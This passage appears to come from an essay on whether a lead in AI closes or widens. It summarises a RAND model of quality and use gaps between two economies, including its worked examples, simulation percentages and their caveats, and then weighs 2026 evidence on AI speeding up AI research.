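The automated researchers would still need computing power for their experiments, which is a reason to doubt the most extreme speeds. But this need doesn't necessarily help the followers, because many of them have much less computing power than the leaders.

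Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND study of lasting AI leads, built a model of when such a lead closes. It has two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, in how widely they use AI, and in hardware. Leaving hardware shortages and the initial head start aside, the central part works like this:

change in quality gap = λ₁ × quality gap + β × use gap

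change in use gap = ρ × quality gap + λ₂ × use gap

A lead in quality tends to shrink by itself as ideas spread if λ₁ is negative, while a positive λ₁ means that better AI helps the leader improve AI faster. β measures how much the leader learns from wider use, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI increase use. The gaps close if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative and λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than β × ρ.

In one of Sytsma's examples, λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The lead closes because λ₁λ₂ (0.0625) is larger than βρ (0.005). In another example, λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. Here λ₁λ₂ (0.04) is smaller than βρ (0.81), so the lead grows even though λ₁ is negative. A company can therefore pull ahead because its many customers help it improve, without AI taking over AI research.

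Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values. The lead closed in only about 20% of them, and this share hardly changed when the leader's head start rose from 3 months to 24. A longer head start mainly made the final gap larger. The share of runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years rose from 46% to 62% if investment could adjust quickly. λ₁ was positive in 96% of all runs with such an extreme gap.

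These percentages are not forecasts. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs before anything else happened. The upper limit comes from a short calculation:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

Here 1.4 is the current yearly growth rate of AI software progress on a logarithmic scale, and 4 is how many times faster automation makes that progress. The 0.5 is the assumed share of software progress that matters for quality, and the 0.25 is the assumed share of the speed-up that the leader keeps despite imitation. If the leader kept only a twentieth, the result would be about 0.1. The model describes whole economies with AI that can fully replace human workers, so its results don't transfer directly to two companies with today's models.

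Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether AI can greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's internal model found the core of a new 3-SAT algorithm without human input, which shows that AI can lead difficult research at least in mathematics. But a computer can check a finished proof, while improving an AI model often requires expensive experiments whose results are harder to judge. In April, Anson Ho of Epoch AI thought that AI was still speeding up AI research only modestly, but that was six months before the 3-SAT result.

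Followers will also get AI systems that can do research. If an open-weight model matches the leader's model four months later, its users can then automate much of the same work. They may still fall further behind during those months if each improvement makes the next one come faster. We can't estimate the size of that effect from the history of the five societies, because guns did not help design better guns.
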